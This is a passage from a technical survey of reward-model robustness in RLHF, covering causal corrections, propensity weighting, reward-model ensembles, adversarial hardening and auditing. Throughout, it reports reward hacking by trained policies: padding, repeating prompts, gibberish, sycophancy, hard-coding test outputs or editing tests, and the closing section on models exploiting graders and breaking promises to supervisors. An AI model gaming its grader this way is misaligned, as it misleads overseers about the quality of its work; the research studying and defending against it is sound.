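For length, they trained on the Alpaca dataset and compared their method with an ordinary reward model plus a simple length penalty. Their policies had higher win rates at comparable lengths. Stronger penalties also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher, which is consistent with either successful correction or overcorrection.

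The named feature can also be in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues sorted 35,567 comparisons into 60 demographic groups, and the unconditional penalty roughly halved a measure of discrimination in the policy's decisions, from 0.121 to 0.058. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sets a more direct standard, that the policy's conclusions, recommendations and tone should have the same distribution for two prompts that differ only in demographic information. Its training compares rewards as a practical substitute for comparing those distributions. Equal treatment should produce equal rewards if the reward model scores only what matters, but very different answers can also earn the same reward, so a match does not establish that the policy treated both prompts equally.

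### Compressing and splitting the representation

A penalty on length does nothing about confidence or flattery. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no list of spurious features. It squeezes the language model's internal representation $h$ of a prompt and answer into a smaller representation $z$ and computes the score from $z$ alone. Training aims to maximise

$$I(z;r) - \lambda\, I(h;z)$$

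where $r$ stands for the labellers' preference and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This is known as an information bottleneck. It discards whatever does not help to predict preferences.

The bottleneck does not use causal information, so it keeps a spurious feature that predicts well. In the substance-and-length example, the best single number to keep is the same weighted sum that least squares gives. InfoRM can remove irrelevant noise from a score, but its objective does not favor removing length.

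Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by splitting the representation in two. The score depends only on a "causal" part $z^c$ with 128 dimensions. A "non-causal" part $z^{nc}$ with 512 dimensions is supposed to hold attributes such as length and style. They call the method CausalRM, a name that Wang, Pan and colleagues also gave to an unrelated method in the same year. The loss is

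$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{KL}}^{nc} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts together, which penalizes discarding information. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a small extra model that tries to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part. The adversary learns to lower this loss while the rest of the network learns to raise it, so the non-causal part should reveal nothing about preferences.

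The causal claim assumes that the causal and spurious factors are separable and that the spurious ones do not predict the labels. The second assumption fails in the cases that matter most. The loss sorts features by whether they predict preferences, not by whether they are causal. If labellers tend to prefer longer answers, length helps the adversary predict the labels, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction term then favours storing it in the causal part, where it can affect the score.

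### Results for the split representation

Yang and colleagues nevertheless report good results. They trained reward models on solutions to mathematics problems, then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on each model's score. GoalRM, one of the methods they compared, learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected answers and is not presented as a causal method. The table gives averages over three runs. Familiar problems are those drawn from the same sources as the training data.

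| Reward model | Its accuracy on familiar comparisons | Policy's accuracy on familiar problems | Policy's accuracy on other problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The new method did best, but GoalRM achieved most of the same improvement over the ordinary reward model. InfoRM's accuracy on comparisons was less than two points below the ordinary model's, yet the policy trained on it collapsed. Yang and colleagues traced the collapse to incomplete solutions that lacked the required box around the final answer, so the policy's mathematical ability may have fallen less than its score did. They also ran InfoRM with its recommended compression strength of 0.1, a hundred times the strength in their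 own method, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of splitting the representation.

A language model judged the policies' answers in open-ended dialogue. The policy trained with the new method won 54.8% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.1%, with the rest tied. It won 42.3% and lost 16.1% against GoalRM's policy.

To test robustness, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than when trained on clean data, while InfoRM lost 4.0 points and the new method lost 1.7.

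This success is surprising because the phrase predicted the training labels very well and nothing in the loss marks it as spurious. Removing the adversary lowered the score by 3.3 points in this test, while removing both KL terms lowered it by 24.6 points and left the reward model below chance. Limiting the information in each part seems to matter more here than the adversary that was meant to separate causal from spurious features.

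### Reconstructing the prompt's intent

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) base a training signal called CARP on the observation that a good answer usually reveals the question. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer, and use the reconstruction error as a sign of how far the answer departs from the prompt's intent.

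The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them written by different language models. The four answers have the same purpose but differ in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they share. In a test on 300 answers, it gave the original a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one answer each did so 83.3% of the time, so varying the answers helped more than adding prompts.

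If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the errors for the preferred and rejected answers, the reward model's loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_w - r_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores and $k$ sets the strength of the correction. To fit the labels, $r + ks$ must take the place of the ordinary score. The learned score $r$ is therefore the ordinary score minus $k$ times the reconstruction error, and an answer that departs from the prompt's intent loses points.

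Lu and colleagues trained reward models on 70,000 comparisons. At 9 billion parameters, their method reached 86.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary model and 85.9% for their adaptation of RRM. At 2 billion parameters, it reached 74.5%, above the ordinary model's 72.5% but below RRM's 75.5%. When the 9-billion-parameter models picked the best of eight answers, their method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the chosen answers were about 3% shorter.

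The causal argument assumes that an answer's representation is the sum of a part due to the prompt's intent and a part due to style, and that style is independent of the prompt. But real prompts influence style. Expert questions get answers with more jargon, and complicated questions get longer answers, so a decoder could use jargon or length to help identify the question.

The decoder's error also does not indicate which answer is better. The preferred answer had a lower error than the rejected one in only 48.7% of test pairs, about the same as chance. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the error provides information the labels lack. But their argument that the correction strengthens the causal effect of intent requires preferred answers to have lower errors on average, and in the training data the difference was slight.

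Relevance can also conflict with what the designers want. The best reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, which reveals less about the request than compliance does. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off for pairs where the preferred answer has a much higher error, but safety accuracy still fell from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller model. They also warn that a false answer on the right topic can have a low error. A policy might exploit the same weakness by restating the question in every answer, but best-of-eight selection searches too few answers to show whether it would.

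### Weighting feedback by the chance of receiving it

Clicks, copies and upvotes are far cheaper than paid comparisons, but users decide when to give them. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and users would rate each one 1, 3 or 5 if they had to. They mostly rate the answers that they feel strongly about:

| Opinion | Answers | Chance of a rating | Ratings received | Weight per rating | Weighted count |
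|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike (1) | 100 | 20% | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Indifferent (3) | 600 | 5% | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Like (5) | 300 | 50% | 150 | 2 | 300 |

The true mean is 3.4, but the mean of the 200 ratings is 4.3. To recover the true mean, one weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of being given, which statisticians call its propensity:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{o_i\, v_i}{p_i}$$

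Here $N$ is the number of answers, $v_i$ is the user's opinion of answer $i$, $p_i$ is the propensity, and $o_i$ is 1 if the user gives a rating and 0 otherwise. Since the average of $o_i$ is $p_i$, the average of each term is $v_i$. The weighted counts in the table match the original numbers of answers, so the weighted mean is 3.4. To train a reward model, one replaces $v_i$ with the loss on answer $i$.

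The idea predates today's chatbots. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied it to clicks on search results, which depend on both the results' relevance and how the engine presents them. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied it to ratings and derived the bias that a wrong propensity causes. If $\hat p_i$ is the estimated propensity and $p_i$ the true one, the weighted average loses a fraction $1 - p_i/\hat p_i$ of that item's contribution. For example, if a developer thinks that indifferent users rate 10% of answers when they actually rate 5%, the weighted average falls to 2.5, which is as far from the true value as the uncorrected 4.3. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of answers would raise it to about 3.6.

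The method also requires every kind of output to have some chance of receiving feedback. If indifferent users never rated anything, no weighting could recover their opinions. Even at a 5% rating rate, 30 ratings represent 600 answers, so a few unusual users can change the result considerably.

A harder requirement to meet is that nothing hidden affects both a user's opinion and their chance of leaving a rating. Developers don't know the opinions of users who left no rating, so they estimate propensities from the prompt and the answer. In the example, if the prompt and answer didn't help predict users' opinions, every answer would get the overall propensity of 20%, and the weighted mean would be 4.3 again.

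### Clicks and upvotes that are also wrong

Users also press the wrong button or upvote without reading. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, combine propensity weights with a loss that allows for such errors. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, an earlier paper from an overlapping group, derive a loss of this kind. Let $\rho_{01}$ be the share of satisfied users whose feedback is negative, and $\rho_{10}$ the share of dissatisfied users whose feedback is positive. If $\ell(1)$ and $\ell(0)$ are the ordinary losses for a satisfied and a dissatisfied user, the corrected loss for positive feedback is

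$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\rho_{10})\,\ell(1) - \rho_{01}\,\ell(0)}{1 - \rho_{01} - \rho_{10}}$$

and the one for negative feedback swaps the roles of 0 and 1. Averaged over the errors, the corrected loss equals the loss that perfect feedback would give. With $\rho_{01} = 0.2$ and $\rho_{10} = 0.1$, an answer that satisfies 50% of users gets 45% positive feedback. The correction subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.7, which returns 50%.

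To estimate the error rates, Li and colleagues assume that at least one case in the data is certain to satisfy the user and at least one is certain not to. If the worst case still gets positive feedback 10% of the time, then $\rho_{10}$ must be 0.1. The estimates therefore depend on the most extreme predictions of a fitted model, which are often its least reliable.

The correction also assumes the same error rates for every answer, and flattery violates this assumption. Suppose flattery raises the share of dissatisfied users who give positive feedback from 10% to 30%. A flattering answer that satisfies 50% of users now gets 55% positive feedback, from which the correction estimates that 64% are satisfied. The reward model would still favour flattery, because the method can only remove errors that are unrelated to the answer's style.

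Wang, Pan and colleagues report that their method improved policies' results by 49.2% on the safety benchmark WildGuardMix and by 32.7% on HarmBench. Both benchmarks test for harmful answers, so they do not measure whether the method reduces a preference for flattery or length.

### Doubly robust estimation

Developers can protect themselves against some errors in the propensities by also training a model to guess the missing values. With $\hat v_i$ as the guess, the doubly robust estimate is

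$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat v_i + \frac{o_i\,(v_i - \hat v_i)}{\hat p_i}\right)$$

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's guesses and uses the ratings to correct them. Suppose the model guesses 1 and 3 correctly but guesses 4 for the answers that users would rate 5. The mean guess is 3.1. The 150 ratings of 5 are each one point above the guess and count double because their propensity is 50%. Averaged over all 1,000 answers, they add 0.3 and give the true mean of 3.4. If the guesses are all correct, the correction is zero and wrong propensities don't affect the estimate. If the guesses are wrong and the model also puts the propensity for liked answers at 25% instead of 50%, those ratings count four times and the estimate is 3.7.

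Thus the estimate is right if either the guesses or the propensities are right. This does not help with a hidden cause of both opinions and ratings, because that can make both the guesses and the propensities wrong.

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared these estimators with ImplicitRM, their method for learning from user actions such as copying an answer. Using three datasets with known ratings, they simulated users who copied only some of the answers they liked. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect.

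| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers count as failures | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| SelectMix (treats missing copies as label errors) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On two of the datasets, the simplest weighting did no better than leaving the problem uncorrected. These estimators assume that the recorded feedback includes real negatives, but here they had to treat every uncopied answer as a negative.

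ImplicitRM instead estimates the probability that the user is satisfied with each answer and the probability that the user would copy a satisfying answer. It then uses these to split each uncopied answer between success and failure. In the earlier example, 70% of users were satisfied, and they copied good factual answers far more often than good conversational replies. An uncopied factual answer therefore counts as 48% success and 52% failure, and an uncopied conversational reply as 69% success and 31% failure.

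The copying rate, however, gives only the product of the two probabilities. The 3.5% rate for conversational replies fits 70% satisfaction with a 5% chance of copying as well as it fits 5% satisfaction with a 70% chance. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated split is correct, but the data alone cannot guarantee that the split is correct. ImplicitRM did well in the simulations, and a policy trained on its score reached 0.88 on WildGuardMix, against 0.77 with the method that counts uncopied answers as failures. Real users may fit the method's assumptions less well than simulated ones. A developer could check by asking some users who did not copy a reply what they thought of it.

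### What could serve as an instrument?

Economists often deal with hidden confounders by finding an instrumental variable, something that changes the cause of interest but has no other connection to the outcome. Fokoué proposes this for reward models. With $Z$ as the instrument, $D$ as the quality of the response and $Y$ as people's preference, the estimated effect of quality is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,D)}$$

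Fokoué suggests randomly assigned templates that fix an answer's format independently of its content. Random assignment rules out hidden causes of the template, so it is a good way to measure the effect of format. But the template is a poor instrument for quality, because labellers may also like how it makes an answer look. Suppose one unit of quality raises approval by one unit. If a bulleted template improves quality by 0.1 by making the answer clearer, and raises approval by a further 0.2 through its appearance, the estimated effect of quality is 0.3/0.1, or three times the true effect. If the template leaves quality unchanged, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

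A better candidate would change an answer's substance without changing anything else that labellers notice. For example, developers could randomly give the policy access to a reliable source, but its answers might also become longer and more confident. Holding length and confidence fixed would require edited pairs like Crome's. The formula also needs a measure of quality for $D$, and a developer who had one would have much less need for a learned score. Fokoué offers no experiment that would resolve these difficulties.

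Instruments look more promising for the problem of silent users. A chatbot could request a rating after randomly chosen answers. The request would change the chance that users rate an answer but, unless it annoyed them, not their opinion of it. In the example with 1,000 answers, if nearly everyone who saw the request responded, their average rating would be close to 3.4 without any propensity model. If fewer responded, developers could still compare the ratings given with and without the request. A large difference would suggest that unprompted ratings misrepresent what users think. The comparison would not reveal a taste for flattery, which users who respond to the request may share with those who rate unprompted.

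## Hardening a score against a policy that searches for its errors

To use causal correction, developers need some knowledge of what makes a score go wrong, such as which features are spurious or which attributes matter. In hardening, they look for bad outputs that score high, then use them to retrain the reward model or to reduce the reward for similar outputs, without having to know which feature caused the error.

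The hard part is recognising bad outputs that score highly. The earliest methods checked each score against other reward models.

### Disagreement between reward models

If developers train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, the models make partly different mistakes. An answer that only one of them rates highly is therefore suspect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of such an ensemble:

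$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The second takes the most pessimistic score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with strength $\lambda$. Suppose five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | True value | First model | Other four models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
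|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Padded | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to give off-topic answers, but all three rules rank the good answer above the off-topic one. The mean gives the weakest protection. If the first model scored the off-topic answer 8, its mean would be 1.6 and it would rank first, while its minimum would still be 0. None of the rules helps with padding, because every model overrates it by the same amount.

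Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models against a gold model. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, they found no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty, but they did find it when they used the mean and the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

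Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty strength of 0.01 was enough with these rules, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited the policy's improvement.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human-labelled data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on the same task. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

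Two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, so they were less useful as a check on one another. The highest-scoring of 64 summaries beat a summary from the reference policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

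Each reward model's scores also contain an arbitrary constant, which makes it harder to combine them by taking the minimum. A model that happened to add 5 to every score would never supply that minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the training data, only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers had that format. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the score measured factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble favoured the change in each case.

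Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for ambiguous cases that resemble the training data, but far from that data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Random seeds cannot fix this, however many of them there are. Write each reward model's score as

$$r_i = r^* + b + e_i$$

where $r^*$ is the true value, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is an independent error that averages zero. Averaging removes the $e_i$ and leaves $b$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the matching result for the optimised policy. As the number $n$ of reward models grows, the true value that the policy achieves approaches what it would achieve under the score $r^* + b$, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their bound contains a constant that can be as large as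 $\exp(2M/\beta)/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest score in absolute value, so under a weak KL penalty it promises little for an ensemble of realistic size.

The shared error may also explain why the two 2023 experiments had different results. Coste and colleagues' labels came from the gold model, with some reversed at random, so they had no systematic bias relative to the gold model's scores. Human labels can have a systematic bias, and every reward model trained on them will learn it.

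### How Adv-RM searches for bad answers

An ensemble responds to whatever the policy produces. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead train a separate policy, before the real training begins, to find answers that fool the reward model. They call the method Adv-RM.

It uses two reward models, a target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, with both scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy receives the reward

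$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the reference policy's answers to prompt $x$. The constant $C$ is large enough that the second case is always worse than the first. The attacker therefore has to score above the threshold before it can gain by finding answers that the second model rates very low.

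Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough. Suppose one answer scores 4 under the target model and 1 under the second model, while another scores 1 and −2. The models disagree by three points on both answers, but the first is probably good, since both models score it above average. Bukharin and colleagues therefore give the second model's score far more weight, trying values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, the first answer's reward is $4 - 10(1) = -6$ and the second answer's is $1 - 10(-2) = 21$.

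One round of hardening then goes as follows:

1. Collect the answers that the attacker wrote during its training.
2. Keep those that score above the threshold and have an unusually large gap between the two models, at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's answers.
3. Pair each one with an answer from the reference policy that the target scores above average, and label the reference policy's answer as better.
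4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.

The next round attacks the new reward model. After two rounds the attacks no longer succeeded, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped.

No human labels the new pairs, so the method depends on the filter selecting answers that are actually bad. In a test with a gold model, the gap between the two reward models was almost uncorrelated with quality on the reference policy's answers (−0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it on the attacker's (−0.70). The gap is thus a good sign of a bad answer only where it is large. On ordinary answers it is mostly noise, which counts against the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used, because that penalty applies to every answer.

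### What the attacks found and how much retraining helped

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above another answer that the judge preferred. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Target | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Example of a high-scoring answer |
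|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

For comparison, an ordinary policy was trained on each score for three times as long as it took to get the best results. The human judges counted only 18% to 24% of its answers as successful attacks. Many of the rest were still decent answers with excessive formatting or similar quirks.

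The attacks hardly carried over between reward models, so each model has its own weaknesses. On the second target, the human verdict differed from Llama 405B's, which suggests that the same answers can fool a language-model judge too. Judging by the human figures, up to a fifth of such answers are no worse than the alternative, and the automatic label would be wrong for those.

The main benefit of hardening was that policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as they did when trained on an ordinary score. Their peak quality, measured by a gold model, was only slightly higher, and the larger gain was that quality fell less afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed most of the benefit. The whole procedure took about 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

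Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacker's answers because they are too alike. They also acknowledge that the search cannot find a bad answer that both reward models rate highly. For example, if both models overrate padding, the attack will not expose that error in the target model.

### Training against several kinds of edit

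Developers can avoid the second reward model by making changes that cannot improve an answer. A typing error or an unrelated sentence should never raise the score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, built training methods on this principle for reward models and for two kinds of search-engine model, all of which assign a number to a text. For an answer $y$ and an edited version $y'$, the loss gains a term proportional to

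$$\max\{0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\}^2$$

which is zero unless the edit raises the score.

They then attacked the reward models in four ways. In the first three, a program edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, until the answer outscored the preferred one. The first attack used typing errors and word swaps. The second used replacements chosen by HotFlip, a method that uses the reward model's own gradients. The third used replacements that a language model proposed to fit the context. The fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table gives the success rate of each attack.

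| Reward model trained against | Typing errors and swaps | HotFlip | Replacements that fit the context | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Typing errors and swaps | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| HotFlip | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of edit gave limited protection against the others. Combined training, which also included small disturbances to the model's numerical representation of each token, did best or tied for best on three of the four attacks. Context-fitting replacements still nearly always succeeded, but took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Some of those successes may be legitimate, because enough replacements can turn a bad answer into a better one.

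At medium training strength, the combination slightly lowered the reward model's ordinary loss on held-out comparisons, but at high strength it raised the loss above its level without adversarial training. The policies did not show the same decline. Under the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained with the medium-strength reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 42.6%, while the policy trained with the high-strength one won 46.5% and lost 42.5%. Held-out loss is therefore a poor guide to how strongly to train, and a developer would do better to train a policy at each strength and compare the results.

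### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Both of these methods change the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave it as it is and train a second network to recognise when a policy is exploiting it. Their method sets two models against each other. The Hacker is a policy that tries to score high without being caught, and the Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and outputs a probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward, apart from a KL penalty, is

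$$r(x,y) + 0.5 \log A(x,y)$$

An answer loses 0.06 points when the Auditor assigns it an 89% probability of being genuine, and 0.78 points when that probability is 21%.

The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are preferred answers from the original comparisons. To pick out exploits among the Hacker's answers, Beigi and colleagues compute

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, both in activation space. It equals 1 if the two directions are the same. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so $G = 2$. If $C = 0.9$, the Hacker's answer looks like more of what the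 labellers liked, and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C = 0.2$, its high score comes from something other than what the labellers liked, and $S$ is 1.6.

This rule could also mark down an answer that is better than the preferred one in an unexpected way. It will tend to pass flattery if the labellers preferred the flattering answer, because flattery then lies in the direction of their preferences. Beigi and colleagues concede that their method may miss failures that come from the preference data.

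Once the Auditor is trained, a new policy learns from the score multiplied by $A^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its score and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%. The scores have to be positive for this to work, since multiplying a negative score by a factor between 0 and 1 would raise it.

The table shows results for one of the three language models tested. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means hard-coding the expected test outputs or changing the tests.

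| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary score | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Score multiplied by the Auditor's output | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The audited policy was almost as helpful as the one trained on the ordinary score (78.6 against 79.2) and solved slightly more programming problems. It still gamed the tests about five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning.

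Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor keeps checking throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor before that training starts, so the score multiplied by its output is also a fixed target that a policy could learn to exploit. Their better argument is that the Auditor has already faced an opponent trained to evade it. When they doubled the weight on evasion to make that opponent more evasive, sycophancy fell from 36.4% to 34.9%, but helpfulness also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9.

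Exploitation spread from one domain to another. A Hacker trained only to game programming tests became more sycophantic, with a rate of 58.7% against 36.2% before training, and one trained on sycophancy gamed tests 28.3% of the time instead of 4.2%. The defence carried over less evenly:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
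| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length worked well on the other, but code gaming required its own training examples. An Auditor trained only on conversation may therefore not protect an agent that writes software. An Auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit did nearly as well on each as one trained on that kind alone.

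### Relabelling fresh outputs in rounds

Training a policy against a reward model also searches for the model's errors, and developers can have people label the outputs this search finds. These labels help because, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, the first reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs, few of which deserve a high score, so it is unreliable at the high scores the policy later reaches. In iterated training, people label new outputs from the updated policy, and developers retrain the reward model on those labels and then train the policy again.

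Relabelling the policy's own answers puts the labels where they are most needed. If the policy pads 10% of its answers, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 padded ones. Relabelling can also catch an error that every reward model shares, as long as the labellers don't share it. It does little about an exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers, and *RLHF Deciphered* notes that it is expensive and slow.

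*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares ways of running the training rounds in AlpacaFarm, a simulated environment for RLHF. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward model came closer to the true preferences, but each round improved the policy less than the one before. Gao and colleagues' formula had predicted such diminishing gains.

Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Other starting points often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round, plausibly because a policy that writes only padded answers gives the labellers no other kind to compare them with.

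### Errors that a finite search leaves behind

A stronger policy may find errors that each of these searches missed. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks stopped working after two rounds, but this showed only that one attacker could no longer succeed. The attacker and the policies they later trained also started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell from the experiment what a larger policy would find. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, larger policies passed their peak sooner.

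A score can pass a large test and still have errors that a policy could exploit. Suppose developers check a million answers sampled from the reference policy and find none that the score seriously overrates. They can then be 95% confident that such answers make up less than about three in a million of that policy's outputs. By the rule from the earlier rare-answer example, an answer that rare can still make up most of the optimal policy's output at $\beta = 0.1$ if the score overrates it by about 1.3 points.

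A trained attacker reaches much rarer answers than random sampling does, but its failure to find serious errors gives no such bound. The reward model may have none left, or the attacker's training may have got stuck.

Tamber and colleagues allowed so many steps because they found that a small attack budget can make a method look more robust than it is. They also stress that none of their methods was perfect against any attack.

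In a training run of limited length, hardening only has to make errors hard enough to find that the policy does not reach them before training stops. The experiments support this aim, though the objection would be decisive if hardening had to remove every error. A developer who moves to a larger policy or a longer run still has to repeat the attack with at least as much computation, because the earlier result no longer covers the policy's search.

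### Policies that act on what they expect the grader to reward

The policies in these experiments mostly find exploits by trial and error. A more capable policy could use what it knows about its grader (the process that scores its outputs) to predict which outputs will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research that training for capabilities can make a model more inclined to do this.

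They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

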